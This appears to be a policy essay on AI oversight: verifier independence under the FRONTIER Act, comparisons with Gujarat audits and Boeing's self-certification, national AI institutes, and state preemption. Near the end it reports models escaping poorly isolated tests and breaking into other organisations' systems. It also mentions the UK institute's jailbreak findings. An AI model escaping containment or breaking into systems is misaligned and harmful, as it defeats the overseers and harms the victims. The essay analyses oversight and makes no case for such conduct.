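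The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. It is still strong evidence against letting a company choose its own auditor with nobody checking the auditor's work, as most voluntary certificates for agents do.

The FRONTIER Act would keep part of the old Gujarat system. The largest developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and large developers would choose and pay their own annual auditors. The U.S. House text forbids tying an auditor's pay to the result, and forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other. But verifiers would want repeat business. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients, get half of its verification income from each, and might hesitate to offend either.

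The bill would also require the verifier to send its report to officials and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't press for changes before officials saw it. Officials could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the measurements. However, the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would have little to lose apart from its licence.

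Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods, because the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in the field. But competition can also reward the most lenient verifier, as it seems to have done in Gujarat. And if the harm is a rare catastrophe, a bad verifier might operate for years before anything exposed it. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

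Congress could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund. The bill already has officials collect a registration fee from large developers, and they could collect verification fees the same way. Purely random assignment might work badly with so few qualified verifiers, since an expert in biological weapons could be assigned to a developer whose main danger is cyberattacks. The same conflict of interest arises in Utah, where lawmakers are considering mandatory audits, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

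The Gujarat reform would suit auditors of refund agents better than verifiers of frontier developers, because a second assessor can review the same 200 refunds, just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Two honest verifiers may disagree about whether a plan for catastrophic risk is good enough, and no measurement will settle it. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made the related point that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures.

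### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets manufacturers' own staff do much of the checking. Some Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, several inquiries examined how MCAS was assessed under this arrangement. MCAS was software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

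The US House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control system, activated wrongly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the respondents with this authority reported possible undue pressure.

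The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, and key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change.

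Still, airliners became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. In 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over who exercises delegated powers and prohibited managers from interfering with those people.

A team inside an AI company that signs off on the company's own model is in much the same position as those Boeing employees. Licensed verifiers would be under less pressure, since the developer couldn't demote them. But their reports would go to a new federal office, which could become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing. The office would need engineers who can notice what a report leaves out, and it would need to hear about late changes to a model. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to report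 within seven days if it decides an earlier finding no longer holds, but the verifier first has to learn that the model has changed.

### Slow standards and small institutes

Standards bodies have the expertise but have struggled to keep up. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first draft went out for public comment only in October 2025. The delay was a main reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Standards take time partly because national delegations have to agree, but that agreement also makes companies willing to follow them. If the standards arrive too late, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications instead, which should be quicker but may draw less on industry's knowledge.

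National institutes can test a new model within weeks if they have enough staff and access to the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

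The center gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A source attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but because the center no longer publishes its results, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had softened them.

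Congress could make the center's position more secure. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish it in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A broader discussion draft from the same month would have given it $300 million over three years, ten times its present annual budget (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). None of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

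Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a longer record. Its first public trends report drew on two years of tests. Between generations of models, the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the report isn't meant to make policy recommendations, so the institute supplies measurements and leaves the decisions to others.

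But the institute depends on access that it can't demand. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic had also not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and hadn't explained why. The administration reversed its policy in October after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

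A British law could require developers to give access to a model before selling it in Britain, but they could respond by releasing it there later or not at all. The United States has a stronger position because the leading developers are based there. In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

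Larger budgets would help most if the institutes could choose what to investigate. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues made a random group of plants more than twice as likely to be inspected, but the group's average pollution didn't fall significantly. Inspectors had already used their own judgement to find the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to plants where there was less to gain. An AI institute with twice the staff might similarly learn more by spending months on one worrying model than by running the same tests on every release.

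### Whether states may ask for more than Congress does

A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than the federal law does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not published the full text.

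If Illinois wanted to assign auditors to frontier developers at random, the July version would probably prevent it. The November version would allow it if random assignment counted as "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would make that judgement. The judgement would be even harder for a state law that required audits twice as often but exempted more companies.

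Schruers argues for one national approach because state laws can conflict. For example, some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He expects small companies to suffer most, and some to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a growth forecast and is weak evidence of what compliance costs.

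A better argument for a ceiling is that the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone in the country, including people who can't vote in that state.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, replies that states acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. He objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter in June warning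 that the industry would use such a freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) also says there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing laws.

The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor depends largely on how well the federal office would work. If it were as small and unsettled as CAISSI is now, a ceiling would leave developers with one weakly enforced set of rules, and states couldn't make up for the weak enforcement. A floor would let states do so, but a developer might then need several audits under different rules. States could reduce this duplication by accepting an audit that another state had already approved, as long as it was at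 least as strict as their own.

Under either version, a state could still set an error limit for the refund agent. But if courts read "developer" broadly enough to include a company that builds an agent on someone else's model, the July version could block a state from requiring the retailer's vendor to have its agent audited for catastrophic risks, though a refund agent is unlikely to pose any.

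States' rules for deployers face federal pressure. Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on companies that use high-risk systems. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override acts like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a law based on notices, which EPIC said removes many safety and testing requirements, so no court had ruled on the original. At the December panel, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement.

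### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containment, meaning how developers isolate their models, and keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. Frontier models would start with no connection to outside networks and under independent oversight. The scientists want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on the rest.

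In CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, scientists argue that voluntary commitments aren't enough, and researchers point to models that escaped poorly isolated tests and broke into other organisations' systems. National rules are a poor fit for such escapes because a model can reach systems in other countries over the internet. If a foreign company's agent attacks a country's hospitals, that country can't send inspectors to the laboratory where the test took place.

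Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act does cover foreign developers that sell their models in the EU, but it gives the EU much less power over a model that is still being tested in another country and may never be sold in Europe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to bad engineering and doesn't see them as evidence of an existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but bad engineering is a reason to have containment standards. His view is a stronger argument against creating a new world body to write them, since ordinary security standards might be enough.

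Such a body could work like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes aviation standards and audits how well national authorities apply them, though only those authorities can ground an aircraft. An AI equivalent would need the United States and China to take part, since most leading developers are based there, but Trump has rejected executives' calls for a coordinated global approach. Inspections would be especially hard to negotiate, given how easily Washington cut off a close ally's testers. A registry would require less of governments, which would only have to pass on reports they already collect, and a few countries could start one without waiting for the others.
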